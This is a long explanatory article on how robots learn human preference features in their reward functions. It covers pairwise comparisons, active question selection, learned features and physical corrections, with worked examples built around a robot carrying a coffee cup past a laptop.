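# Learning preference features in a robot's reward function and adapting pre-trained preference models to new tasks

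## What is a preference feature, and how does a robot act on one?

Preference learning in robotics is the study of how a robot can learn from people how they want a task done. When a robot carries a cup of coffee across a kitchen, one person may want it to move quickly, another may want it to keep the cup away from the laptop, and a third may care most about how close the arm comes to her face. A preference feature is a measurable aspect of the robot's behaviour that a person may care about, such as the length of the path or the time the cup spends above the laptop. Researchers give each feature its own term in the robot's reward function, which the robot uses to score its possible behaviours, and then try to learn from the person how much each term should count.

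This raises two problems. First, the person may care about something that the robot's reward function has no term for, so someone has to teach the robot that term. Second, the robot would have to learn preferences from scratch for every new task or person, unless it can start from a preference model, which is a model of what people like, trained on earlier tasks. Work on both problems starts from the same few definitions.

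### The reward as a weighted sum

A *state* describes the robot and its surroundings at one moment. For a factory arm that assembles a chair, Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, take the state to be the positions of the arm's joints and of the objects in the scene, and an *action* to be a movement of the joints. A *trajectory*, written τ, is the sequence of states that the robot passes through, together with its actions where those matter. A *feature* turns each state into a number, and adding up that number over all the states of a trajectory gives the trajectory's total for the feature, Φ(τ). Each feature has a *weight*, θ, which fixes how much the feature counts and in which direction. The reward of the whole trajectory is then

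R(τ) = θ·Φ(τ) = θ₁Φ₁(τ) + θ₂Φ₂(τ) + …

with one product for each feature. This linear reward is still the usual starting point: *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) uses it, and so do Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*. Because the features add up step by step, a robot that hovers over a laptop for twice as long takes twice the penalty.

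Preference features are often simple geometric measurements. Merker and colleagues use four in a simulated coffee scene: the horizontal distance from the robot's hand to a laptop, the horizontal distance to a person, the height above the table, and how upright the cup is. Features can also be more complex. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021) includes a personal-space feature that penalises the arm more for moving in front of a person than for moving at her side.

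That paper opens with a robot carrying a cup over a laptop, risking a spill, until a person intervenes. Much of the later work reuses this example, and a version with two features and invented numbers is enough to follow the mathematics. Route A passes over the laptop, and Route B takes a longer path around it. "Exposure" is closeness to the laptop, added up along the route.

| | Length | Laptop exposure | Reward with weights (−1, −1) | Reward with weights (−1, 0) |
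|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A, over the laptop | 1.0 | 0.8 | −1.8 | −1.0 |
| Route B, round the laptop | 1.3 | 0.1 | −1.4 | −1.3 |

In the first case, both weights are negative because the person wants a shorter route and less exposure, and route B scores higher by 0.4. For a person who does not mind the laptop, the weight on exposure is zero and route A scores higher by 0.3. The two routes score equally when the weight on exposure is three-sevenths of the weight on length.

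Doubling both weights would double every reward, so the same route would still be better. Shi and Knox (2026) point out in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* that only the direction of the weight vector affects the ranking, so n features leave n − 1 numbers to find. Two features leave one number, a kind of exchange rate between extra distance and risk to the laptop.

### From a reward to a movement

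A reward only ranks trajectories, so the robot needs a way to turn that ranking into movement. One way is to use a *planner*, a program that searches for the trajectory with the highest reward. In the cup example, it would consider routes A and B and many others. Trajectory optimisers such as CHOMP start with a rough path and gradually bend it to improve its score. The other way is reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries actions, often in simulation, and gradually adjusts its *policy*, the rule by which it chooses its next action, to favour those that earn more reward. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as alternatives, either of which the robot can use once it has the weights.

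A planner and a trained policy are less interchangeable when a person is standing next to the arm. Mehta and Losey use a planner because, they argue, reinforcement learning takes time and needs trial and error, which may be neither possible nor safe in that situation. A trained policy is also harder to adjust when the person's preferences change. If the person starts to care about the laptop, a planner has to search again with the new weight, while a policy generally needs more training, and a policy trained purely by imitation has no explicit reward to change.

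### What the task requires and what the person would like

Staying still would earn a higher reward than either route in the table. The robot would travel no distance and not expose the laptop, so its reward would be zero, which is more than −1.4. Something other than these two preferences must make the robot deliver the cup. The simplest remedy is to restrict the planner to trajectories that end at the goal, so that the features only rank different ways of getting there.

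Narcomey, Tsoi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Human Preferences Over Robot Behavior as Soft Planning Constraints*, formally distinguish hard constraints from soft ones. A hard constraint is something the task cannot succeed without. A soft constraint is a preference about how the robot does the task, and the person will accept a plan that breaks it if keeping it is too burdensome or conflicts with something else. When a robot helps a cook, passing the ingredients the recipe needs is a hard constraint, while how the robot moves about and how often it opens the cupboards are soft ones. When it tidies a room, it must pick up every small object, but the order is a soft constraint. The researchers give the hard constraints to the planning program as goals and have the robot learn only the soft ones, reasoning that designers often know the requirements in advance and these stay fixed, whereas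 preferences differ between people and can drift over time.

Someone has to decide which quantities are preference features and which are constraints. Merker and colleagues also simulate an arm that carries a utensil past a person, with the distance to the person as one of four weighted task features. In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on the other features can in principle outweigh a closer pass. That trade-off is appropriate for a laptop whose owner is mildly careful. For a sharp knife, a designer may want to rule it out entirely, which means removing the distance from the sum and making it a constraint.

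### Why split the reward into features at all?

The alternative is a single neural network that maps the raw state to a score. Mehta and Losey build one because a robot will eventually face a task for which nobody programmed the right features. Their network doesn't need a list of features in advance, but it can take known features as extra inputs, which makes the linear reward a special case.

The main argument for separate features is that the robot needs less data to learn a reward. The raw state in Bobu and colleagues' experiments has 27 position coordinates for the joints and objects, plus the orientation of the hand. A network over such inputs has thousands of parameters, but a person at home will give only a handful of answers or pushes. With four features, the robot has four weights to estimate. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) describes learning a person's reward directly from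 states and actions as typically intractable. Bobu and colleagues also warn that a reward learned over the raw state from demonstrations may stop making sense far from those demonstrations.

Features are also easier to interpret and reuse. A person can see from a weight of zero on laptop exposure why the cup went over the keyboard, but nobody can see this from the parameters of a large network. The definition of "distance to the laptop" stays valid when the robot carries soup instead of coffee, even if the weight has to change. Shi and Knox add that linear rewards make possible techniques such as successor features, which represent how much of each feature a policy will accumulate. Multiplying these totals by a different person's weights and adding the results gives the policy's value for that person.

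A weighted sum is by itself too crude to represent human preferences. For example, a full cup above a laptop is worse than an empty one, and no fixed weight on distance can express that. The standard solution, which Shi and Knox trace to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, is to keep the sum linear but allow the features to be arbitrarily complex. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) does this for cups of varying fullness by making the features depend on the context, while the reward remains a linear combination of them. This approach is sound, but the difficulty then lies in producing such features.

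Shi and Knox propose a procedure for designers to produce these features. The designer lists the objectives, asks why each one matters until the answers become fundamental, and then finds something measurable that stands for each fundamental objective. For a car, "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time", which is measured by the trip's duration in seconds. The robot may still be able to game the measure, or several measures may count the same thing twice. For robots in homes, Bobu and colleagues consider it impossible to specify in advance every feature that users might care about. The designer of the cup-carrying robot, for example, may never have thought of laptops. The reward then has only a length term, so the robot takes route A, and no adjustment of the weight on length will make it go round the laptop.

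### How a person's choices depend on the reward

The weights are in the person's head, and the robot sees only what the person does. To learn from that, it needs a model that links the reward to behaviour. For a choice between two options researchers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. In its exponential form the probability that a person prefers route B to route A is

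P(B over A) = exp(R(B)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B)))

and this depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Equal rewards give 0.5. With weights (−1, −1) route B is ahead by 0.4, and the person chooses it with probability 0.60. With weights (−1, 0) it is behind by 0.3, and the probability is 0.43. These figures describe the person's answer and not the robot's movement: a planner that has the weights (−1, −1) takes route B every time.

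The noisily rational model, also called the Boltzmann model, extends the formula to any number of options and adds a parameter β:

P(τ) = exp(βR(τ)) / Σ exp(βR(τ′))

where the sum runs over all the trajectories τ′ that the person could have chosen. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed how far this one formula reaches. A comparison is a choice between two trajectories, and a demonstration is a choice among all the trajectories that the person could have shown. They also gave a reason for the exponential form. Suppose that all one knows about a person is that her choices come, on average, within some margin of the best reward. The noisily rational model is the distribution that adds the fewest further assumptions to this.

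The parameter β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect consistency. The person with weights (−1, −1) chooses route B with probability 0.55 at β = 0.5, 0.60 at β = 1 and 0.98 at β = 10. The plain Bradley–Terry formula corresponds to β = 1. Doubling β has the same effect on these probabilities as doubling all the weights, so choices alone cannot distinguish a consistent person with mild preferences from an erratic one with strong ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) accordingly notes that estimating β requires a calibration reward, one the researchers already know.

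In practice, researchers often fix β in advance. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that setting it too high is particularly harmful, because the robot then treats mistakes as preferences. Narcomey and colleagues measured the effect of noisy answers using simulated users who answered ten questions each. A method that treated every answer as correct identified all three of a user's preferences in 90% of cases when the answers contained no noise, but in 7% at β = 1. A network trained on slightly noisy answers did so in 22% of cases at β = 1.

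With a single β, the robot also treats all of a person's mistakes alike. Merker and colleagues give each feature its own β, where zero means that the person did not attend to that feature when she answered. In the cup example, a person with weights (−1, −1) cares about the laptop but might overlook it when comparing the two routes. She would then choose B with probability 0.43, the same as someone who does not care about the laptop, so the robot cannot tell from her answer alone whether she overlooked it or does not care about it.

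With more than two options, the noisily rational model can give too much probability to groups of similar options. At β = 1, adding two near-copies of route A lowers the probability of route B from 0.60 to 0.33, although nobody's preferences have changed. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested this in *LESS is More* by asking people recruited online to choose between routes round an obstacle. With one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. In a separate group of 37, who saw three good routes on the right and one on the left, 41% went left, whereas the noisily rational model predicted 23%. The paper's own model, which gives less weight to trajectories that resemble one another, predicted 47.5%, and the difference from the observed figure was not statistically significant. The sample is small, but the failure follows from the formula. It would matter most for demonstrations, where the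 alternatives form a continuum of similar paths, and it does not arise when only two routes are compared.

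## How do comparisons between behaviours show what a person wants?

A robot can show a person two behaviours and ask her which one she prefers. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) uses such comparisons because people often struggle to demonstrate a movement on an arm with many joints, or to put a number on how good a movement was. A comparison is easier to give, but it carries at most one bit of information, so much of the research is about learning more from each answer.

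### From an answer to a belief about the weights

Suppose that the robot already has the right features, path length and laptop exposure, and lacks only the weights. It shows the person the two routes for the coffee cup. Route B is 0.3 longer than route A and has 0.7 less exposure, so

R(B) − R(A) = 0.3θ₁ − 0.7θ₂

where θ₁ is the weight on length and θ₂ the weight on exposure. If the person never made mistakes, a choice of B would mean that this difference is positive. The weights for which it is exactly zero form a straight line through the space of possible weights, and her answer would rule out everything on one side of that line. With three features the boundary is a plane, and with more features it is the equivalent in more dimensions. Each question about a different pair of routes draws another boundary, and the region that agrees with all the answers shrinks.

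Since people do make mistakes, the robot only lowers the probability of the weights on the wrong side. It keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to every possible set of weights, and updates it after each answer with Bayes' rule:

P(θ | answer) ∝ P(answer | θ) × P(θ)

The Bradley–Terry formula gives P(answer | θ). In a simple example, the robot considers only two kinds of person and thinks them equally likely. One cares about the laptop, has weights (−1, −1), and chooses B with probability 0.60. The other does not care about it, has weights (−1, 0), and chooses B with probability 0.43. If the person chooses B, the robot's belief that she cares about the laptop rises from 0.50 to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.43), or about 0.58. If she chooses A, it falls to 0.41. Raising the belief from 0.50 to above 0.95 would take nine choices of B in a row.

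In practice, the weights can take any value, so the robot cannot list every possibility. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, represent the robot's belief by 1,000 sampled weight vectors, which gather around the plausible values as the person answers more questions. In simulations, where they know the true weights, they measure progress by the cosine of the angle between the true vector and the average of the belief, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction.

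### Which question should the robot ask?

The cup question is weak because both of these people would find the two routes nearly equal. A robot that selects its own questions, which is called active learning, can look for a pair of trajectories that separates the possibilities better. Sadigh and colleagues had a computer construct such pairs from scratch for a simulated car among other vehicles, searching for the two trajectories whose comparison would remove the most "volume" from the belief. The less likely a set of weights made an answer, the more volume that answer removes from it. Because either answer is possible, the robot picks the question for which even the less informative answer removes as much as possible. In the driving simulations, this method found the desired reward faster than methods that did not select their questions or did not construct them.

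Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a flaw in this criterion. Volume removal favours questions whose answers the robot cannot predict, but an answer can be unpredictable either because the robot does not know what the person wants or because the person can hardly tell the options apart. Suppose a robot is learning how fast it should reach for a plate, and it treats all speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second as equally likely. The question that divides this range in half compares 4.9 with 5.1 metres per second, a difference nobody can see. The researchers proved that the best possible question by this criterion is to show the same trajectory twice. They argue that the method had worked in practice only because the search tended to get stuck on other questions before reaching that one.

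They replaced volume removal with expected information gain:

information gain = H(answer) − average over θ of H(answer | θ)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fifty-fifty choice and 0 when the choice is certain. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is how unsure the person herself would be, averaged over the preferences she might have. A good question has a high first term and a low second one.

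The table shows both criteria applied to the cup, starting from even odds on the two sets of weights. In the last row, the differences between the routes are ten times as large, so route B is 3 longer and has 7 less exposure.

| Options shown | P(B) if weights are (−1, −1) | P(B) if weights are (−1, 0) | Belief in (−1, −1) after B | Volume removed, at least | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
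| The same route twice | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 bits |
| Routes A and B | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.488 | 0.02 bits |
| Routes with tenfold differences | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.485 | 0.80 bits |

Volume removal ranks the three questions in exactly the wrong order. For either person, information gain favours the last question, which is also the easiest to answer.

Bıyık and colleagues compared the criteria on four simulated systems, each with 100 randomly drawn sets of true weights, and the robot learned faster with information gain on all four. They also ran a study in which 15 people judged a simulated car and a simulated ball-tossing robot, and 12 people judged a Fetch robot, a wheeled base with one arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each method in random order. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings. For the car and the tosser, the researchers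 also showed participants the resulting behaviours, and participants preferred the one learned through information gain. With simulated users, however, information-gain questions led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did, so their advantage there was mainly that each answer provided more information.

The same paper describes two other ways to reduce the person's effort. She can answer "about equal", which reduced wrong answers in the simulations. The robot can also account for the burden of each question, such as the time it takes, and stop asking when even the best remaining question isn't worth that burden. All of these methods rely on the noisily rational model to predict which questions a person will find easy, and the researchers name the model's accuracy as their main limitation. If someone tends to overlook the laptop, a question the robot predicts will be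 easy may still get a careless answer.

Selecting a good question also takes time. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) measured averages of 79 to 189 seconds per question on five simulated tasks when the computer optimised each question separately. Producing questions in batches of ten cut the time to between 4 and 6 seconds. The ten individually best questions tend to be near-duplicates, so their most successful method starts with 200 good candidates, repeatedly finds the two most alike and discards the less informative one until ten remain. Batching requires more questions, because the robot can't use the answer to one question in a batch when it chooses the next. Bıyık and Sadigh (2024), in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, later selected the batches with determinantal point processes, which are probability distributions that favour sets of dissimilar items.

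In the 2018 study, ten people each answered 150 questions about the simulated car and the ball-tosser, with four features for each. About 70 answers were enough to learn weights that produced sensible driving, and about 100 were enough for tossing. Most people's driving weights were similar, but two people's weights gave less importance to collisions. One preferred a collision to leaving the road. The other mistook some collisions for near misses, which they thought were acceptable for the sake of speed. Because people answer based on what they think they saw, misreading an animation can distort the learned weights.

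### Learning a reward without hand-made features

Good questions cannot make up for a feature missing from the reward function. If the reward for the cup contains only path length, and the person chooses the longer route B, the robot can only conclude that she made a mistake or likes long routes. If she keeps choosing such routes, the robot will become confident that she likes them. In the doctoral thesis *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh (2017) warns that learning may never converge on a person's true reward if the designers left out a feature.

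The thesis also uses comparisons to estimate how inaccurate a learned reward is. Whenever an answer contradicts the learned reward, the error must be at least large enough to reverse the ranking of the two trajectories. Sadigh estimated a bound on the error from 100 answers, then searched for human driving that was consistent with that bound and would cause a crash. At that bound, an autonomous car's planned lane change remained safe, but its planned crossing of an intersection did not. This kind of test can show designers that their reward isn't good enough, but it doesn't identify the missing feature.

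*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) makes the form of the reward more flexible by replacing the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a statistical model of an unknown function. The inputs are still hand-designed features, so the laptop can affect the reward only if someone has included it.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, dispensed with hand-made features. Their reward model is a neural network that takes an observation and an action and returns a score. Three processes run side by side:

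1. The robot acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts its policy to earn more of the reward that the network currently predicts.
2. A person sees pairs of clips from the robot's recent behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and says which clip is better, that they are equally good, or that she cannot compare them.
3. The network trains on all the answers so far.

To train the network, the researchers add up its scores over each clip, put the two totals into the Bradley–Terry formula and minimise the cross-entropy loss:

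loss = −Σ log P(the clip that the person chose)

The sum runs over all the answers. When the network gives a clip of route B a 0.60 probability of being chosen, the loss for this answer is 0.51 if the person chooses B and 0.92 if she chooses A. Training changes the network's parameters so that the chosen clip gets a higher total and the other a lower one. The answers don't identify which moment in a clip made the difference, so the network has to learn this from many clips in which good and bad moments occur in different combinations. The researchers also assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make some mistakes even when the difference is obvious.

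With 700 human answers per task, this method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 answers per game. The method also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward function, with 900 answers in under an hour. Contractors needed three to five seconds per answer on average, so 700 answers take between 35 minutes and an hour.

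The timing of the questions matters too. When Christiano and colleagues asked all of them at the start of training, the network learned only part of the true reward, because the policy later reached situations that none of the clips covered. In the game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the rallies became extremely long. Selecting questions was also less reliable than it is with four weights. They trained several networks and asked about the pairs on which these disagreed most, but on some tasks this worked worse than asking about random pairs.

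*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) made this approach more efficient, mostly by improving what the robot does between questions. An untrained robot moves at random, so a person comparing two of its first clips sees twitching in both and has little reason to prefer either. PEBBLE therefore starts by having the robot explore without human input. The robot earns a reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited, so that its first clips show a variety of coherent movements. This trains the policy to explore but, unlike pre-training on earlier tasks, gives the robot no information about what people like.

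PEBBLE also reuses old experience. When the reward model changes, the rewards stored with past movements become out of date, so Christiano and colleagues used learning algorithms that rely on fresh experience. Lee and colleagues instead recalculate the reward of every stored movement whenever the model changes, which lets the robot keep learning from all of them. PEBBLE outperformed earlier preference-based methods on simulated walking and manipulation tasks.

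Lee and colleagues tested several ways to select questions, including picking the pairs for which the reward model's prediction is closest to fifty-fifty. This method has the same weakness as volume removal, since the prediction may be even because the two clips are equally good. Disagreement between several networks is a better sign that the robot has something to learn, because networks that have all learned that two clips are equal will not disagree.

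Learning without hand-made features thus takes many more answers. Four weights took 70 to 100, while a network took 700 on a simulated robotics task and 5,500 on an Atari game. The tasks differ, so these figures only indicate the order of magnitude. The difference in human time is smaller, because short clips are quick to judge. Compared with earlier work that used hand-coded features and whole trajectories, Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons but needed less than ten times as much human time. Even so, few people would spend an hour teaching a robot to carry one cup. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), Palan, Landolfi and colleagues combine comparisons with demonstrations because they consider it very inefficient to learn a continuous function with many dimensions from yes-or-no answers alone.

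### Adding one learned feature to the hand-made ones

Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, took a middle course. They kept a short list of hand-made features and let a neural network add one more, which it learned from the same comparisons. Their reward is

R(τ) = θ_hand·Φ_hand(τ) + θ_new Φ_new(τ)

where Φ_new is the network's output, added up over the trajectory. The setting was a simulated road with three lanes, on which another car changes from the right lane to the middle one. The participant judges how a robot car should drive around it. The four hand-made features measure how well the robot car stays in its lane, keeps its speed, drives straight ahead and avoids the other car.

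The small network takes the car's sideways position, heading, speed and distance to the other car, passes them through one layer of 100 units and returns a number between −1 and 1. That range keeps the learned feature on a similar scale to the hand-made ones. The researchers also tried learning more than one feature, but the extra ones were redundant and didn't improve the predictions much.

In the first of two learning phases, the robot uses only the hand-made features, asks questions and updates its belief about the features' weights with Bayes' rule. The researchers decided against using information gain to select the questions because it produced absurd ones, such as asking the participant to choose between a car that crashes repeatedly into its neighbour and one that leaves the road and drives backwards. Instead, their program picks two plausible but clearly different sets of weights,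 works out the best trajectory for each and shows the person both.

In the second phase, the network trains on the recorded answers with the cross-entropy loss. The predicted probability of each answer depends on the full reward, including the hand-made features, so the network reduces the loss mainly by capturing what those features do not explain. The weights start from their first-phase estimates and change only once every 20 passes through the data, while the network changes on every pass.

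Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 selected questions, 70 for training and 30 for validation, and then 75 test questions that were the same for everyone. For each person, the researchers trained the network 40 times from different starting points and kept the five versions that best predicted the validation answers. With the learned feature, the reward predicted the test answers 2% to 21% better for 14 of the 15 people. The exception was the driver whose answers the hand-made features already predicted best.

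If these gains are percentage points, the smallest corresponds to one or two of the 75 answers and the largest to about 16. The network improved the predictions for nearly everyone, even though it has roughly 600 parameters and had only 70 training answers per person. With the hand-made features alone, the car's best trajectories were practically identical for almost all the participants. Adding the learned feature made them differ from person to person, and all but one were still safe. The unsafe one belonged to the driver whom the new feature had not helped.

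To see what the learned feature meant, the researchers plotted its value while varying one or two inputs. For the first participant, the value peaked sharply when the car pointed straight down the road. It fell near the other car and outside the lanes, and was highest just to the left of the other car. They interpreted the last pattern as a wish to keep up speed and stay with the traffic. The plot was the same in front of and behind the other car because the network received the distance between the cars but not which one was ahead. After they added an input for whether the gap was growing or shrinking, the plot showed that this participant preferred to be in front. The extra input did not have the same effect for every participant.

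The plots show what the network responds to, but unlike a single preference such as "distance to the laptop", the learned feature mixes something personal with heading, lane position and collision avoidance, which the hand-made features already measure. This overlap also makes the hand-made weights harder to interpret. For some drivers, the learned feature was higher for turning right, and a high weight on the hand-made heading feature cancelled this out. Someone who looked only at that weight would think these drivers cared unusually strongly about driving straight.

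The experiment's design also limits what the network could discover. Every trajectory in the training and test questions was the best one for some set of weights on the hand-made features. If the cup-carrying robot chose trajectories this way, with path length as its only feature and a preference for short paths, it would show only routes over the laptop, and no answer could reveal that the person wants it to go round. Katz and colleagues suggest learning the feature while questions are still being asked, so that the feature can influence which trajectories the person sees.

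### When two features always change together

Some ambiguities remain however many answers the person gives. Suppose that the laptop's owner is sitting right in front of it, so that every route that stays farther from the laptop also stays farther from her by the same amount. The robot has a third feature for closeness to the person, with weight θ₃, and the difference between the two routes becomes

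R(B) − R(A) = 0.3θ₁ − 0.7θ₂ − 0.7θ₃ = 0.3θ₁ − 0.7(θ₂ + θ₃)

The answers depend only on the sum of θ₂ and θ₃. A person with weights (−1, −1, 0), who worries about the laptop, and a person with weights (−1, 0, −1), who doesn't like the arm near her, both choose B with probability 0.60. If the two features change together in every question, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of both explanations by the same factor, so their relative odds don't change. This matters only when the owner walks away, because the robot then still carries the coffee around the laptop with the first set of weights but straight over it with the second.

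This is a problem even when the features match only approximately. If route B reduced closeness to the person by 0.65 instead of 0.7, the two people would choose B with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.59. The robot would typically need roughly ten thousand answers to this question to be 95% sure which of them was answering.

The robot can distinguish the two features by asking about routes on which they differ, such as one that passes close to the laptop but far from the person. One of the question costs that Bıyık and colleagues tested helps here, because it favours pairs of trajectories that differ mainly in a single feature. In a simulator, the program can also change the scene. Sadigh and colleagues point out that a learned reward depends strongly on the environments and trajectories that the robot experienced in training, and their method constructs questions in which other cars move as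 well. In a kitchen, if the person is sitting at the laptop, the robot may have no route that passes close to one but far from the other. It would then have to wait until she moves or ask about an imagined scene.

A robot with a list of features can check which of them have changed together in its questions, but a reward network has no such list. It may rely on any property of the clips that happens to fit the answers, and if the clips come from similar situations, many properties will fit equally well. Some of this freedom is harmless. Adding the same constant to the reward of every moment changes no comparison between clips of equal length, and Christiano and colleagues rescale the rewards to an average of zero. But if the person was worried about the laptop and the network learned to penalise closeness to her instead, its predictions will be as accurate as if it had learned the right feature,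 until she and the laptop are in different places.

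## How does a robot learn from a correction and notice that a feature is missing?

A person who sees a cup of coffee heading for her laptop will probably push the arm away before the robot can ask her anything. Robots most commonly handle such a push with impedance control, which makes the arm behave as if a spring connected it to its planned path. The arm gives way under her hand and returns to the path when she lets go, so she has to keep pushing until the cup is past the laptop. *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) argued that the robot should treat the push as evidence about its reward function. The robot planned the path that scores highest under that function, so if the person objects to the path, the function is probably wrong.

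### From a push to new weights

A push moves the arm at one point on its path, but the reward scores whole trajectories. The robot therefore first estimates which trajectory the person had in mind, by bending its planned path in the direction of the push:

τ_corrected = τ_planned + μA⁻¹U

U is the force at the moment of the push and zero at every other moment, and μ sets how far the path bends. The matrix A ties each point on the path to its neighbours, so that they move together while the start and the goal stay in place. Without these ties, a single point would jump sideways. The robot then compares the feature totals of the two trajectories and moves its weights along the difference:

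θ′ = θ + α(Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned))

where α sets the size of the step. Suppose that the robot starts with a weight of −1 on length and 0 on laptop exposure, so it plans route A, and that the push bends this into route B. Length rises by 0.3 and exposure falls by 0.7. With α = 1 the new weights are (−0.7, −0.7), route B scores −0.98 against −1.26 for route A, and the robot replans to go round the laptop. With α = 0.5 the weights become (−0.85, −0.35). Route A is then still ahead by 0.01, and the person has to push again.

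The plus sign is correct for weights on rewards. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu et al.) writes the rule with a minus sign, which fits weights on costs, where a higher number is worse. Using the minus sign with reward weights would change (−1, 0) to (−1.3, +0.7), and the robot would seek out the laptop.

The rule follows from the noisily rational model, to which Bajcsy and colleagues add that pushing costs the person effort. After they approximate the sum over all the corrections she could have made, the best weights after one push are those that maximise

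θ·(Φ(corrected) − Φ(planned)) − ‖θ − θ₀‖² / 2α

The first term favours weights under which the corrected trajectory scores much better than the planned one. The second term keeps the weights close to their initial values, θ₀. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update, in which α determines how readily the robot moves away from θ₀.

This gives the robot a single best guess at the weights instead of a full belief, which would take too long to compute while someone is holding the arm. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) compared the two on a simulated task small enough to compute the full belief. The normalised regret, a measure of lost reward, was 0.62 with the single guess and 0.55 with the full belief.

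A robot could also follow the bent path without learning anything. Losey and colleagues simulated this in a task with a cup and a laptop. The person had to make more corrections than with the learning robot, which kept clear of the laptop by itself after four corrections. Changing the reward also affects parts of the path that the person never touched. If the person pushes the arm away from one obstacle, the robot keeps farther from the next one too.

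Bajcsy and colleagues tested the rule with ten people, all with technical backgrounds, and a seven-jointed JACO2 arm. The arm carried a cup but tilted it, held it too high or moved it over a laptop, and participants had to correct it. They did each task twice with the learning robot and twice with impedance control alone. With learning, they used less force, spent less time pushing and got trajectories closer to the desired one (p < 0.0001 for all three). On a seven-point scale, they rated the robot's understanding of the task at 5.1 with learning and 1.7 without. Participants did not find the learning robot more predictable, and one thought a hard push sometimes made it "fall into another mode".

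These results show that the update works when the robot already has the right feature. Each task had only two features, speed and the one that needed correcting, and the researchers had shown participants the trajectory to aim for.

### Updating one feature at a time

With more features, a push can teach the robot things the person did not intend. Someone who pulls a cup down towards the table may also tilt it or draw it closer to herself, and the rule adjusts the weights for all of these. Even in the cup example, the weight on length shrank from −1 to −0.7, although the person only wanted to protect her laptop and could not do so without making the route longer.

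In 2018 the same group introduced a variant that updates only the weight of the feature that changed most. In the cup example this is exposure, so the weights become (−1, −0.7) and the weight on length stays the same. Losey and colleagues derive the variant from the assumption that a person means to change one feature at any given moment. Ideally, the robot would work out how adjusting each weight in turn would change its best trajectory, and pick the weight whose effect most resembles the push. This is too slow, so they assume that changing a weight mostly changes its own feature, which reduces the calculation to finding the feature that changed most. The features must then be on comparable scales. If the designer had measured exposure in units ten times as large, its change would be 0.07, and the robot would update the weight on length instead.

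Losey and colleagues compared the two rules on a simulated person who wanted the cup closer to the table but tended to accidentally pull it towards her body. She had to intervene in an average of 5.24 timesteps when the robot updated every weight, and 3.56 when it updated only one. With a simulated person who pushed perfectly, the two rules produced the same behaviour. A person can still correct several features during a task when the robot updates one weight at a time, because she can correct a different feature at the next moment.

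### When no known feature explains the push

Both rules assume that the robot has a feature for whatever the person is correcting. If length is the only feature and α = 1, pushing the arm from route A to route B raises the weight on length from −1 to −0.7. The robot still plans route A, because any negative weight on length favours the shortest route, so the person pushes again. After the fourth push the weight is +0.2, and the robot now prefers long routes but has learned nothing about laptops.

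*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) extended a 2018 method that lets the robot notice that a feature is missing. The method uses β, the parameter of the noisily rational model that represents how reliably a person picks the better option. The robot estimates β along with the weights, instead of fixing it in advance, and treats it as a measure of confidence that its features can explain what the person does. The table shows the probability of choosing route B over route A.

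| Features and weights | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only, −1 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Length and exposure, (−1, −1) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

If the person chooses B and the robot knows only about length, increasing β makes her choice less likely. The best estimate is therefore β = 0, which means the robot treats her choice as random. When exposure is also a feature, some weights make B more likely as β grows, so the estimate of β can stay high.

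This requires two restrictions on the weights. The weight vector must have a fixed magnitude, because doubling β would otherwise have the same effect as doubling the weights. The possible weights must also exclude far-fetched explanations. A weight of +1 on route length, for example, would explain the choice of B by implying that the person likes long routes. Bobu and colleagues ruled this out in their experiment with demonstrations by allowing only weights that penalise a feature.

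For that experiment, 12 people guided a JACO arm by hand as it carried a coffee cup from a shelf to a table. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and closeness to the laptop. Its inference covered 19 sets of weights and nine values of β from 0.01 to 100, and the researchers used 1,500 sampled trajectories to represent all possible demonstrations.

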